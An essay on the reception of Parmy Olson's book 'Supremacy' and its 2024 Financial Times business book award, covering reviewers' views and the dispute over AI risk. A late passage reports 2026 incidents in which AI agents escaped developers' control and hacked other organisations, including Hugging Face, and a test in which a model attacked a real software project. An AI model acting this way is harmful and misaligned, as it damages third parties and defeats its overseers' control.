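# The reception of Parmy Olson's "Supremacy" and its Financial Times Business Book of the Year award

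## The book and how it won the 2024 award

*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World*, by the journalist Parmy Olson, is about the rival artificial intelligence companies OpenAI and DeepMind and what became of each once it needed a technology giant's money. It came out in September 2024 and won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award on 9 December. The newspaper has given the award annually since 2005, and the asset manager Schroders began sponsoring it in 2023.

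Olson writes a technology column for Bloomberg Opinion from London. She previously reported for Forbes and The Wall Street Journal, and in 2012 she published *We Are Anonymous*, about the hacker collective Anonymous. She has written about AI since 2016, according to her publisher's biography in BookCurl's *Supremacy* listing. At The Wall Street Journal, she reported that DeepMind had secretly tried to break away from its owner, Google, and she was the first to do so, according to the biographical note on the podcast Keen On America. She told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that this little-known episode was one of her reasons for writing *Supremacy*.

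### What the book argues

DeepMind is the older company. Demis Hassabis, a former junior chess champion with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit whose founders included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Musk was motivated partly by alarm at Google's purchase of DeepMind. Both companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. The term is loose, and Olson's use of it varies. In interviews in November 2024, she described AGI to Hendrix as AI as capable as the human brain and to Keen On America as AI that surpasses it.

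Olson argues that Altman and Hassabis wanted AGI to serve humanity, but lost much of their independence by turning to Microsoft and Google for the money and computing power they could not raise alone. As she told Keen On America, Facebook offered $800 million for DeepMind but would not accept the founders' demand for an ethics board with legal control over any future AGI. Google offered $650 million and agreed to the board, which Olson says was never formed. The founders then spent years drafting plans to leave Google and become a separate organisation, with figures such as Barack Obama and Al Gore in mind for its board. Google signed a term sheet promising $15 billion over ten years, but changed course during the pandemic and integrated DeepMind more closely. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book (*Supremacy*, 2024), Altman gave up OpenAI's nonprofit model for Microsoft's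 funding because he thought humanity would be best served if OpenAI built the technology as soon as possible.

Olson does not accuse either man of bad faith. She told Hendrix that the force at work was the "gravitational pull" of companies that optimise for profit and growth. She also said that the book is fundamentally about control, and that she would have called it *Governance*, except that nobody would buy a book with that title.

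Critics later disagreed about which dangers of AI such a book should focus on. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased outputs, misuse of copyrighted work and the exploitation of data workers. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that very capable AI acts destructively in ways people cannot stop, up to human extinction. The American publisher's description, as reprinted by the bookseller Lignina, calls a present harm, the profit-driven spread of flawed and biased technology, "the real threat". Olson's main subject, who controls the companies, bears on both dangers. A firm that answers only to shareholders may release a biased product too early. DeepMind's founders wanted an independent board because they expected to build AGI and did not think a single corporation should own it.

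### How the award works

Andrew Hill, a senior business writer at the Financial Times (FT), launched the prize in 2005, when he was the paper's opinion editor, and still organises it. It goes to the book that offers the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". Hill explained the wording in Outthinkers' *Decoding the FT and Schroders Best Business Book of the Year Award* (2024), a podcast recorded after the 2024 decision. He said that "compelling" alone might produce a lot of weighty, worthy and rather dull contenders, and that "enjoyable" lets judges mark down a book they stopped reading halfway through.

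The organisers later added the criterion that a book should stand the test of time. Hill called this slightly contentious, since nobody can really tell at the time, though he thought the past winners had held up well. The definition of a business book is broad enough to include biographies, histories and novels.

Publishers enter their books, and Hill's team also invites entries for books it has spotted. Hill said there are usually around 600 entries; Schroders (2025), the award's sponsor, gave more than 700 for 2024. FT journalists reduce these to about a hundred, and a small group then debates which 15 or 16 to longlist. Hill said the group also tries to get the mix right, because nobody wants a longlist made up entirely of books on technology or economics. A book on AI therefore competes partly against other books on AI. A panel of senior judges then chooses a shortlist of six and a winner.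 The winner receives £30,000, and the other five shortlisted writers receive £10,000 each.

The FT's readers longlisted *Supremacy* three weeks before it was published, and the judges shortlisted it a week after. Cazenove Capital's *The Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year 2024* dates the longlist to 19 August and the shortlist to 17 September. St. Martin's Press published the American edition on 10 September, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Supremacy*, and Pan Macmillan published the British one on 12 September, according to the bookseller Booky's *Supremacy* listing. A few trade reviews, including Publishers Weekly's, were available by the time of the shortlist, but newspaper critics can have had little influence on the early rounds.

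Ten people judged the final. Modern Diplomacy's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2024), which reproduces the award's press release, lists them, and three came from the organisations behind the prize: Roula Khalaf, the editor of the FT, who chaired the panel; Daisuke Arakawa of Nikkei, the Japanese company that owns the paper; and Peter Harrison, the outgoing chief executive of Schroders. The other seven were:

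- Mimi Alemayehou, founder of the firm Semai Ventures
- Mitchell Baker, executive chair of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser
- Sherry Coutu, an entrepreneur and angel investor
- Mohamed El-Erian, president of Queens' College, Cambridge, who had won the prize himself in 2008
- James Kondo, chairman of the International House of Japan
- Randall Kroszner, an economist at the University of Chicago
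- Shriti Vadera, chair of the insurer Prudential and of the Royal Shakespeare Company

The ten judges have long experience of running, financing and studying companies. None is on the panel as an AI researcher, which is expected for a business prize but limits the verdict's technical authority.

### The field in 2024

*Supremacy* competed with five other books on the short list. Roush (2024) described each in a line in *FT and Schroders announce short list for business book of the year*. In *The Corporation in the Twenty-First Century*, John Kay traces how the digital and service economy has changed the company. In *Tribal*, Michael Morris argues that leaders can put group instincts to good use. Andrew Scott asks in *The Longevity Imperative* how people and governments should prepare for longer lives, and Daniel Susskind weighs economic growth against the inequality and environmental damage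 it can bring in *Growth: A Reckoning*. *Unit X*, by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, is also about technology and gives an insiders' account of the Pentagon's attempt to buy from Silicon Valley.

Hill discussed all six on 3 November, five weeks before the ceremony, in an interview with Roell (2024), *The Best Business Books of 2024*. He said there had been no huge books that everyone knew were coming. The year before had brought Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk and Michael Lewis's book on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The 2024 longlist was more even, so Olson did not beat an obvious favourite. As organiser, Hill was glad the list was more even because the prize could draw attention to books that were not already getting much.

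Hill was more guarded about the subject. Many AI books had already been published, a couple had made the longlist, and he and the colleagues who filtered the entries had asked how long any of them could stay relevant when the field was moving so fast. He called *Supremacy* "a book in the moment", a journalistic investigation with a broader warning about using AI to serve commercial interests.

The doubt had some basis. Olson finished writing at the end of 2023, according to a later episode in which Keen asked her what she would have added with hindsight, so the manuscript was about a year old when the judges chose a winner. By then Hassabis had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and OpenAI was moving to restructure itself away from its nonprofit origins. But such news dates a book's details faster than its argument, and Hill told Roell that OpenAI's push to become for-profit had borne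 out Olson's argument. He also passed on an objection someone had put to him, that rival AI models exist and the speed at which start-ups are developing offsets the risk that a few giants will own the field. This objection challenges the book's thesis, but the judges did not address it in their published comments.

### The reasons the judges gave

Only two of the ten explained the choice in the announcement, which the trade magazine The Bookseller (2024) also carried. Khalaf called Altman and Hassabis two of the most influential entrepreneurs of the day and said that Olson, in a "deeply reported account", "brilliantly frames the development of artificial intelligence as a thrilling race". Harrison said the shortlist was evenly matched and called the book a "timely and compelling winner", with insights into the technology that were "impossible to find elsewhere". Schroders later said the book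 won for its compelling account of the origins of AI and the rivalry between the founders.

These reasons concern timing, reporting and story, and they closely match the award's criterion. "Compelling" is the award's own word, "thrilling race" presumably corresponds to the requirement that the book be enjoyable, and exclusive reporting is a fair reading of "insight". None of the reasons addresses whether the book will stand the test of time, which Hill had called the big question about AI books five weeks earlier, and Harrison's "timely" is praise for nearly the opposite quality.

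Khalaf's sentence also leaves out Olson's argument. It presents two entrepreneurs racing to master a technology, build a business and dominate the future, which is a fair description of the plot. Olson's thesis is that the race made both men lose the purpose they started with, and that the winners were Microsoft and Google. Someone who read only Khalaf's sentence would not know that the book is critical of anyone. Neither statement addresses whether Olson is right about AI's present harms, whether she gives loss-of-control risk its due, or whether the independent boards the founders wanted would have made anyone safer. Press statements are short and celebratory, and the judges may well have argued about all of this in private. The award as announced is evidence that ten well-placed readers found the book gripping, current and well sourced, but it is very little evidence about whether the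 book's view of AI is correct.

*Supremacy*, a journalist's inside story of technology companies, was also about as typical a winner as this prize has. It was the fourth technology book to win in five years, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Financial Times has chosen the best business book of the year* (2024), which relayed the FT's own report. (The same article puts books about Donald Trump's finances and Bill Gates among the last contenders, but neither was on the shortlist.) Modern Diplomacy's *The Shortlist for the 2024 Business Book of the Year Award* (2024) lists the other three: Sarah Frier's *No Filter*, on Instagram, in 2020; Nicole Perlroth's *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*, on the trade in cyberweapons, in 2021; and Chris Miller's *Chip War*, on semiconductors, in 2022. The exception was Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong* in 2023, which Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg's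 Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year*, identified as the first management book to win. Frier and Perlroth were reporters, as were Brad Stone and John Carreyrou, who had won in earlier years with books on Amazon and on the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos.

### After the prize

After the award, on 1 January 2025, the FT released a podcast, *Business Book of the Year* (2025), in which Hill interviewed Olson about the book and the importance of oversight as AI enters work and society. The headline of an accompanying article quoted her as saying of AI, "It's not uncontrollable".

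SXSW London's speaker page, *Parmy Olson*, calls *Supremacy* a Sunday Times bestseller but gives no sales figure or date that would link its success to the prize. Goodreads carries a Chinese description of the book that mentions Hassabis's Nobel, so it was written after October 2024. An updated British paperback came out on 31 July 2025, according to London Review Bookshop's *Supremacy* listing. The *Supremacy* page of genialokal, a German bookseller, dates the American paperback to 24 March 2026. The British paperback has a new preface by Olson, which Pan Macmillan advertises directly beneath the award.

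Hill was still worried about durability in November 2025. He told Roell (2025), in *The Best Business Books of 2025*, that the test of time was coming up more often in the judging of AI books than it had in the past for almost any other topic.

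## What reviewers said about the reporting and the story of two rivals

The award's judges praised *Supremacy* for its reporting and for presenting the development of AI as a race. Reviewers mostly agreed that the reporting was good, though one questioned whether it was fair to Google. They were less sure that the race unifies the book, and several of the gaps they noticed result from Olson's decision to build it around two men.

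### The research and its sources

Three trade reviews, which booksellers and librarians use to decide what to stock, were all favourable. Kirkus Reviews called the book an "accessible, insightful exploration" and said Olson demonstrates that reckless greed and ambition drive AI innovation with very little regulatory oversight. Publishers Weekly admired her eye for detail. Booklist gave the book a star, which marks the titles it recommends most strongly. Its reviewer, who reposted the piece online as John the Librarian's *Book Review* (2024), called the book a "frankly terrifying exposé" of the dangers of an unregulated technology market.

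Joshua Huminski, who runs national security programmes at a Washington research centre, was even more enthusiastic. In Diplomatic Courier, a global affairs magazine, he called the book well researched and "superlative business writing", and singled out its portraits of the two founders' motives and insecurities. In the Los Angeles Times, Hiltzik's *A new book chronicles the battle over AI* (2024) praised the book as a "remarkable journalistic accomplishment". Library Journal's *FT and Schroders Business Book of the Year 2024 Longlist* (2024) quoted that line for librarians.

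Olson described some of her research to Hendrix. She interviewed the head of Altman's private school, who called him the best student he had ever taught. Altman often went to the head's office to complain about something a teacher or coach had done, and Olson sees those visits as an early sign of his gift for attaching himself to powerful people. She also spoke to former employees of both companies. One former executive remembered DeepMind managers saying they probably wouldn't have to worry about raising money for much longer, because AGI would abolish the economy. Such details are hard for an outsider to get, but they are former employees' recollections, and reviewers have no practical way to check them. Reviewers who call the book "well researched" are therefore mostly describing the impression it gives.

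David A. Price, who wrote *Geniuses at War*, a book about the Bletchley Park codebreakers, examined Olson's support for one claim more closely than most reviewers did. He too found her story clear and well researched. But he noted that, in her telling, Google "essentially reneged" on its promises of independence to DeepMind, and that nothing in the book indicates she asked Google for comment.

That complaint is fair, because the accusation is serious and much of the book's argument rests on it. It does not prove that Olson never asked. Companies often decline to comment, and book writers do not record every refusal the way newspaper reporters usually do. Google also knew of the underlying story before 2024, since Olson had reported DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy in The Wall Street Journal in 2021. That article makes it easier to trust that DeepMind tried to leave and could not, but judging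 whether Google broke its word requires Google's side. The $15 billion term sheet Olson describes would normally be a preliminary document, and Google may have had its own view of how far it was committed. People who worked for years on a plan that their owner then cancelled have reason to remember the cancellation as a betrayal. They may be right, but Olson's account of the negotiations is better supported than her verdict on who was at fault.

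### What the cover quotations are worth

The most impressive-sounding praise for Olson's sources probably comes from the publisher rather than a critic. Pan Macmillan's Indian site quotes the Financial Times as calling the book "astonishing" and saying that Olson has "exclusive access to a network of high-ranking sources". But the same phrase about her sources appears in the publisher's description of the book, reproduced on BookBrowse, a book recommendation site. Pan Macmillan's South African site also uses "astonishing" twice in the first two sentences of its copy.

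The FT most likely drew on the publisher's description for a short notice, perhaps in its coverage of its own award, and the publisher then quoted the paper. Conceivably, the publisher borrowed from the FT instead. Either way, the phrase is weak evidence about the reporting because the two sources are not independent.

The other newspaper and magazine quotations are about the story. Pan Macmillan quotes The Times ("a compelling warning") and New Scientist ("a riveting tale"), which also called Olson a compelling storyteller. The technology journalist Nicole Kobie reviewed the book for The Times on 27 September 2024, under a headline that described it as "an elegant account of the AI arms race".

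The endorsers of *Supremacy* include three people who know the field well. Madhumita Murgia, the FT's AI editor, wrote that the book reveals startling facts about two heavily scrutinised companies, and she is better placed than most reviewers to know what had already been reported. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, called it "deeply researched". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, praised it for making AI approachable and entertaining through the stories of the people who build it. However, publishers usually seek endorsements from people they expect to be sympathetic, and endorsements leave no room for reservations.

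### Explanations, prose and portraits

Price thought Olson had "done her homework" on the technology and praised her careful but accessible explanations of neural networks, deep-learning models and the diffusion models behind AI image generators. Huminski said the story could easily have drowned in jargon without her clear explanations. Andrew Fowlie (2026), who blogs about physics, statistics and computing, enjoyed the book but told his readers that they would not find explanations of AI in it. These views are compatible if the explanations are good enough to follow the plot but too brief to teach anyone how the systems work.

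Reviewers also disagreed about the prose. Publishers Weekly called it punchy and Huminski called it fluid, while Price thought it "often tends toward the tired" and quoted the sentence "Silicon Valley was the land of crazy thinkers." Publishers Weekly praised Olson for bringing her subjects to life and quoted her description of Altman as "bright as any geek, charismatic as any jock", which Price might well have found tired too. Price considered the prose the least of the book's problems and its dismissal of loss-of-control risk much more serious.

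Reviewers read the portraits of the two founders very differently. The Booklist reviewer called both men idealists, while Kirkus wrote of greed. In *Supreme power*, a review for Dialogue Review, the management consultant Piers Cain described them as competitive, egotistical and undeniably brilliant. John Lanchester, writing in the London Review of Books in 2025, found the book lively and "essentially positive about Altman". Huminski finished it wondering how much of the founders' grand ambition had ever been real.

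Olson is milder than Kirkus's summary suggests and does not accuse either man of bad faith. Her restraint helps her argument, because if Altman and Hassabis meant well and still ended up serving Microsoft and Google, the problem lies in how AI companies are funded and governed, and replacing the founders would not fix it. But a reader who suspects the ideals were always partly a sales pitch, as Huminski half does, will want a harder examination of the two men than Olson gives.

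### Whether the rivalry holds the book together

Publishers Weekly criticized the book's structure most directly. Its reviewer wrote that although Olson frames the story as a clash of titans, there is "surprisingly little direct conflict" between Altman and Hassabis. The exception is a tense dinner in 2020, at which Hassabis accused Altman of enabling bad actors by publicly releasing GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. The reviewer concluded that the book was somewhat lacking in drama.

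Few others found the book boring. Cain called it gripping, Huminski called it riveting, and almost four in five of the roughly 5,270 people who had rated it on Goodreads by March 2026 gave it four or five stars. Khalaf, the FT's editor, had praised the framing as a "thrilling race". Altman and Hassabis could compete through their companies' products and their backers' money while rarely meeting, so Publishers Weekly's observation does not refute Khalaf's, though it does raise the question of how much the rivalry explains.

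The rivalry explains less than the title and subtitle suggest. By Olson's own account, Hassabis and Altman gave up control because of the cost of building AI. The Booklist reviewer took the book to be about competition run amok, in which the need to be first made both men abandon their cautious plans. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman and Musk did not start OpenAI until late 2015, so Hassabis cannot have sold his company because he was racing Altman.

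The race matters more for what came afterwards. Olson told Hendrix that Google kept its own large language model, LaMDA, private until OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then "just jumped in". Competition does explain that haste, but the contest is mainly between OpenAI and Google, and Hassabis is not obviously its central figure. By Price's account of the book, Google Brain, a research unit separate from DeepMind, invented the transformer, the design on which GPT models are built, in 2017. Google was slow to exploit it, which Olson attributes to bureaucracy and to fear for its search and advertising business. Price found these reasons convincing, if conventional. At OpenAI, Alec Radford, an engineer little known outside the field, played the pivotal part in turning transformers into GPT models, and the company's leaders changed direction when they saw his results. None of these turning points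 is a contest between Altman and Hassabis, and Price described the book as centred on Altman, with Hassabis and Musk among the supporting cast.

The pairing works better as a comparison. Both founders wanted enormous sums for research but also wanted to keep control of a technology they considered ethically fraught, and Price called the book thought-provoking on this dilemma. Hassabis sold DeepMind and relied on promises of independence and an ethics board. Altman kept OpenAI separate and negotiated a partnership in which Microsoft invested $1 billion without getting even a seat on the board. If both arrangements had the same outcome, Olson has a stronger case than she would from either company's history alone.

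Price wrote that the Microsoft deal gave OpenAI the independence Altman wanted, whereas Olson counts OpenAI among the companies that a technology giant drew in. Which of them is right depends on what independence means. Formal control stayed with OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023. Lanchester wrote in the London Review of Books that Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, and that four days later Altman was back and the directors who had wanted him out had lost their seats. Two cases are too few to show whether a better-designed arrangement could have lasted. When Hendrix asked Olson whether the founders could ever have kept to their original vision, she said that in the world as it is, the outcome was "maybe" inevitable.

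Olson had another reason for telling the story through people. She told Hendrix that every feature of an app exists because some person chose it, and that readers who forget this may come to see technology as abstract and beyond anyone's control. This is a good reason to include characters in a book about AI, but not to make them rivals or limit them to two.

### What the framing leaves out

Cain's main criticism was that Olson pays relatively little attention to AI work in China and other non-Western countries. He based it on what he described as her own argument, that the race is cultural as well as technological because the people who build AI shape it with their biases and priorities. If so, systems built under different political and economic conditions would be the natural comparison, which the book misses the chance to make.

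The omission is understandable, because a history of OpenAI and DeepMind has to be mostly about California and London, but it became more noticeable after publication. In 2025, Lanchester mentioned in passing that people he knew were running a cutting-edge model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on their laptops. A reader who first learned about AI from *Supremacy* would have had little warning of that. The objection about rival models that Hill had passed on to Roell points to the same weakness, which is that a story with two contestants makes it easy to underrate everyone else.

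Huminski thought the book gave too little attention to governments, writing that Washington "barely features at all." This is probably compatible with Cain's review, which described regulation as a key battleground and said that Olson discusses the European Union's AI Act. A book can weigh the merits of a law and still include no official who influenced OpenAI or DeepMind while they were making their most important decisions. Huminski also accepted that the gap was partly in the history itself. He said that Congress responds to the effects of technology instead of trying to guide its development, and that earlier intervention would arguably not have changed either company's course. Olson would not have disagreed about Congress. She told Hendrix about the Senate hearing, a few months after ChatGPT's release, at which a senator asked Altman whether he would like to be the regulator himself.

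Huminski noted, almost in passing, that Olson has less to say about the underpaid workers who label images to train AI models and who often see the worst material on the internet. This omission should trouble her most, because she wants the public to pay more attention to present harms, and the bad treatment of these workers is one. But they had no part in the rivalry between Altman and Hassabis or in the negotiations with Google and Microsoft, so a plot built on those events has no natural place for them.

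Huminski also observed that the book is almost exclusively about men. The women who do appear warn about bias and harm to marginalised groups, and he compared them to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their companies ignore them, ridicule them and drive them out. This is chiefly a criticism of the companies, and Olson shares it. She told Hendrix that she had given these researchers a chapter called "The Fight Back". It covers "Stochastic Parrots", an early paper on the dangers of large language models that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell of Google co-wrote. Olson said that Google fired both of them within months, and that the firings drew still more attention to their concerns. Olson therefore covers the critics, but she gives their resistance only one chapter in a story centred on two men.

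## The dispute over how the book treats AI risk

The researchers in "The Fight Back" warned about present harms, and Olson shared their priorities. When *Supremacy* came out, she thought that biased, addictive and badly governed AI was the pressing danger and that talk of extinction drew money and attention away from it. The reviewer David Price thought she dismissed the risk of losing control of AI without a proper argument, while another reviewer, Michael Hiltzik, thought she took the technology's promise too seriously. Price's objection has held up better, and by September 2026 Olson had accepted much of it.

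### Olson's view in 2024

In her interview with Hendrix, Olson compared belief in AGI to a new religion. One of her sources, a former effective altruist raised as a Southern Baptist, called AGI "rapture for nerds", a phrase she adopted. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction.) Like the rapture, she said, AGI was always close and never clearly described, and Hassabis would always put it five to ten years away. She thought people at both companies cared so much about reaching AGI that they found it hard to think about side effects.

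She was not sceptical about the technology itself. She thought developers would probably combine language, reasoning and image models with robotics within ten years to make a system with general abilities, and that people would call it AGI whether or not it deserved the name.

Olson focused on more immediate dangers. She mentioned a study that tested the main generative models against the EU's AI Act and found that companies such as Google and Microsoft fell short on fairness. She had interviewed teenagers who spent five to seven hours a day on Character.ai, which offers chatbots with personalities, and she wondered whether such agreeable companions would make real people harder to get along with. She cited social media as a precedent because it spread without proper checks and had side effects that she said nobody could have predicted.

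That last point seems inconsistent with her confidence about which dangers matter. If nobody could have foreseen the effects of social media, it is hard to see how she could rule out effects of AI just because they sound far-fetched.

She also told Hendrix she was intrigued that Altman and Hassabis had both worried about corporate control and "not about killer robots". That contrast is too simple. According to Price, Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they worried about the risks of future AI and wanted to develop it more responsibly than companies like Google would. They distrusted corporate control partly because they thought the technology might be dangerous.

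### The funding comparison

According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Supremacy*, Olson also divides the people trying to make AI safer into two camps. The "AI safety" camp, which includes Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, worries about extinction. The "AI ethics" camp, which includes Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, worries about present harms. Olson says that billionaires have given far more money to the safety camp.

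Wendy M. Grossman, who has written about computers, freedom and privacy since 1991, gave the most striking version of this claim. In her review of *Supremacy*, Grossman wrote that critics of present harms have "1% or less of the funding" of those working on safety for superintelligences "that may never exist". She presents this as something the book shows. The figures that Shortform reports from the book are less extreme:

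| Organisation | Main concern | Money |
|---|---|---|
| European Digital Rights | Present harms | $2.2 million to spend in 2023 |
| AI Now Institute, New York | Present harms | Budget of under $1 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Extinction | $25 million from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin in 2021 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Extinction | $11 million from the charity Open Philanthropy |
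| Center for AI Safety | Extinction | $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 |

The two ethics budgets total at most $3.2 million, about 8% of the $41 million in safety grants. The comparison also mixes annual budgets with one-off gifts from different years.

A larger denominator can produce a ratio like Grossman's. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on present harms, says in a position paper that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and the same $3.2 million is just under 1% of that. But this compares one year's budget at two organisations with what appears to be several years of giving by the largest donor, and it leaves out everyone else who works on present harms. "1% or less" is not a measured figure, though Olson is very probably right that the safety camp had much more money. According to Shortform, Buterin's gift alone exceeded the yearly funding of all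 AI ethics organisations at the time.

It is also unclear whether the safety camp's money came at the expense of the ethics camp, since donors who fear extinction would not necessarily have funded research on bias instead. Both camps have far less money than the industry they criticise. Shortform, citing the book, reports that generative AI start-ups raised $21 billion in 2023, about 500 times the three safety grants combined.

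### Whether Olson dismisses the danger too quickly

Price thought that Olson's "peremptory rejection" of concerns about destructive AI distorted her whole narrative. He argued that nobody really knows why large language models produce behaviour that resembles reasoning, or what is going on inside them, so nobody can rule out an outcome such as AI taking over critical infrastructure. Many people close to the work take the threat seriously, but Price wrote that Olson treats them either as cranks, as when she says that Musk "went down the rabbit hole of AI doom", or as cynics trying to divert attention from race and gender bias. He agreed that bias is important, but called it a non sequitur to insist on choosing between the two concerns.

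Price claimed only that the danger "can't be dismissed", not that a catastrophe would happen. Ignorance is a weak basis for predicting a catastrophe, but it is enough to support his claim. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs a reason to think the models will stay under control, and neither Musk's excitability nor the self-interest of AI executives is one.

Price was less fair about what Olson does say. According to Shortform, Olson complains that the safety camp described the danger vaguely and seldom explained what a wayward AI would do or when. Her argument is reasonable, because legislators can do little about a threat that nobody will describe. But it does not show that the threat is absent, and Price's infrastructure example partly answers it. Olson's list of present harms also extends well beyond race and gender bias to job losses, misinformation, and surveillance by devices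 that record everyday conversations.

The feud Olson describes between the AI ethics and AI safety communities is real. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts how Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, and then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Price's complaint is really that Olson took a side in the feud.

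Olson's best defence would be that attention is scarce, so hearings about extinction take the place of hearings about bias. This could be true, but the funding figures do not establish it, because it is a claim about how legislators, editors and donors behave. The two camps also sometimes need the same thing. Olson objects that OpenAI's secrecy about its training data made bias harder to find, and Price worries that nobody can tell what the models are doing. Letting outsiders examine the models would help with both problems.

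### Whether she believes in the technology too much

Hiltzik liked Olson's portraits of Hassabis and Altman, who "fairly leap off the page", but he thought the book should have been more skeptical about what they were building. AI researchers had promised since the 1950s that faster computers would close the gap with human intelligence, and he thought the goal was still as distant as ever. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, had already written in 1976 that a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Hiltzik argued that modern chatbots merely rework what humans have written and produce only generic text such as press releases and greeting-card verse.

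He also reminded readers that investors had rushed into dot-coms and cryptocurrency, and said AI might "fizzle out" too, in which case the book had come too soon. He thought Olson seemed "overly captivated" and did not seriously consider this possibility until about halfway through the book.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Olson's description of the founders' work as "some of the most transformative technology we have ever seen". But it is little help in predicting how far the technology will go. Learning from human text does not by itself limit a model to writing press releases. The dot-com crash is also an awkward precedent. In February 2026, in *The AI panic ignores something important*, Olson noted that the internet turned out to be as transformative as people had claimed, but took longer than they expected.

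The technology has not fizzled out. METR, a group that measures what AI can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need for it, and most of its tasks involve software. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in the November 2026 report, though the later result came from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Investors may still lose their money, but Hiltzik's doubts about the technology itself now look mistaken. The book's subtitle now uses the past tense, with the Portobello Bookshop listing the 2025 paperback as being about "the race that changed the world".

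Price and Hiltzik could make opposite complaints because Olson thought AI was very powerful but not very dangerous. Hiltzik's position is more consistent. He did not consider the machines intelligent, so he did not expect them to take over anything and thought warnings of extinction came mostly from science fiction. Olson also thought these warnings were a distraction, but she could not use his reason, because she had written in her prologue that she had never seen a field move as quickly as AI had in the previous two years. She therefore needed to explain why AI would not become harder to control as it improved.

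Huminski, writing in Diplomatic Courier, thought the book "leaves unasked" the greatest question: whether generative AI, and eventually AGI, is "worth it in the end". The headline of Hiltzik's review makes a similar complaint, but Hiltzik mainly doubted that the technology would achieve much, while Huminski's question arises even if it does. He also thought the founders were so absorbed in utopia and extinction that they ignored more immediate effects, which are harder to overlook for someone who lives from pay cheque to pay cheque and sees a machine taking over their job.

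Huminski is right that the question is missing. Olson ends by asking whether Hassabis, Altman, Google and Microsoft deserve our trust as they "build our AI future", which assumes that someone will build it. Since she argues throughout the book that these companies cannot be trusted to put the public first, she might be expected to ask whether they should be doing this work at all, even if a history of two companies can hardly weigh the costs and benefits of an entire technology. She did not ask that publicly until later.

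### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Hiltzik claimed in 2024 that AI entrepreneurs warn about the end of civilisation to distract people from nearer problems, such as copyright infringement and chatbots that make up answers. Olson gave a subtler version of this argument, telling Hendrix that Altman leans towards authority and controversy to "inoculate himself" against later challenges. Politicians came away from his world tour after ChatGPT's release thinking he wanted his company to be regulated.

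Even if AI companies gain from talk of extinction, the danger may still be real, just as burglary is real even though locksmiths gain from talk of it. A company's motive is a good reason not to take its word for a claim, but judging whether the claim is true requires other evidence.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks even the claim about motives is wrong. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Price's review includes an example from July 2014, a year and a half before OpenAI was founded, when Altman tweeted that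 AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever".

The survey makes self-interest a poor explanation for why so many people believe AI is dangerous, though it does not prove them right, since researchers can share a mistake. But Alexander's evidence does not rule out a milder suspicion, closer to Olson's, because an executive can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from giving it.

By autumn 2026, direct evidence of destructive behaviour by AI systems had also emerged. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) described how AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their developers' control and hacked other organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examined a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project.

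In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Hiltzik (2026) blames humans for hacks by AI agents. He says that OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that other hacks seem to have happened because managers left the systems to run unattended. He still thinks that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, which he now says include job losses and environmental damage from data centres.

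He may well be right about who was at fault, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. If AI agents need close supervision to stop them from hacking other companies, and their developers sometimes fail to provide it, then loss of control is a practical problem. Hiltzik also relies on researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that a human would have to take part and overcome serious obstacles, but they also wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", which is very nearly what Price had said. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence that AI can act destructively than that it could kill everyone.

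### How Olson's view has changed

In January 2025, an FT headline quoted Olson as saying of AI, "It's not uncontrollable". Her February 2026 column was also sceptical, though it was about jobs. In it she responded to a post by the investor Matt Shumer, viewed more than 80 million times, which predicted that AI would soon wipe out professional work. Olson wrote that the 4,783-word post cited no hard data. She pointed to a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when using AI tools, and noted that the people spreading the most viral claims about AI would probably benefit most from them. She asked readers to prefer "evidence over testimony".

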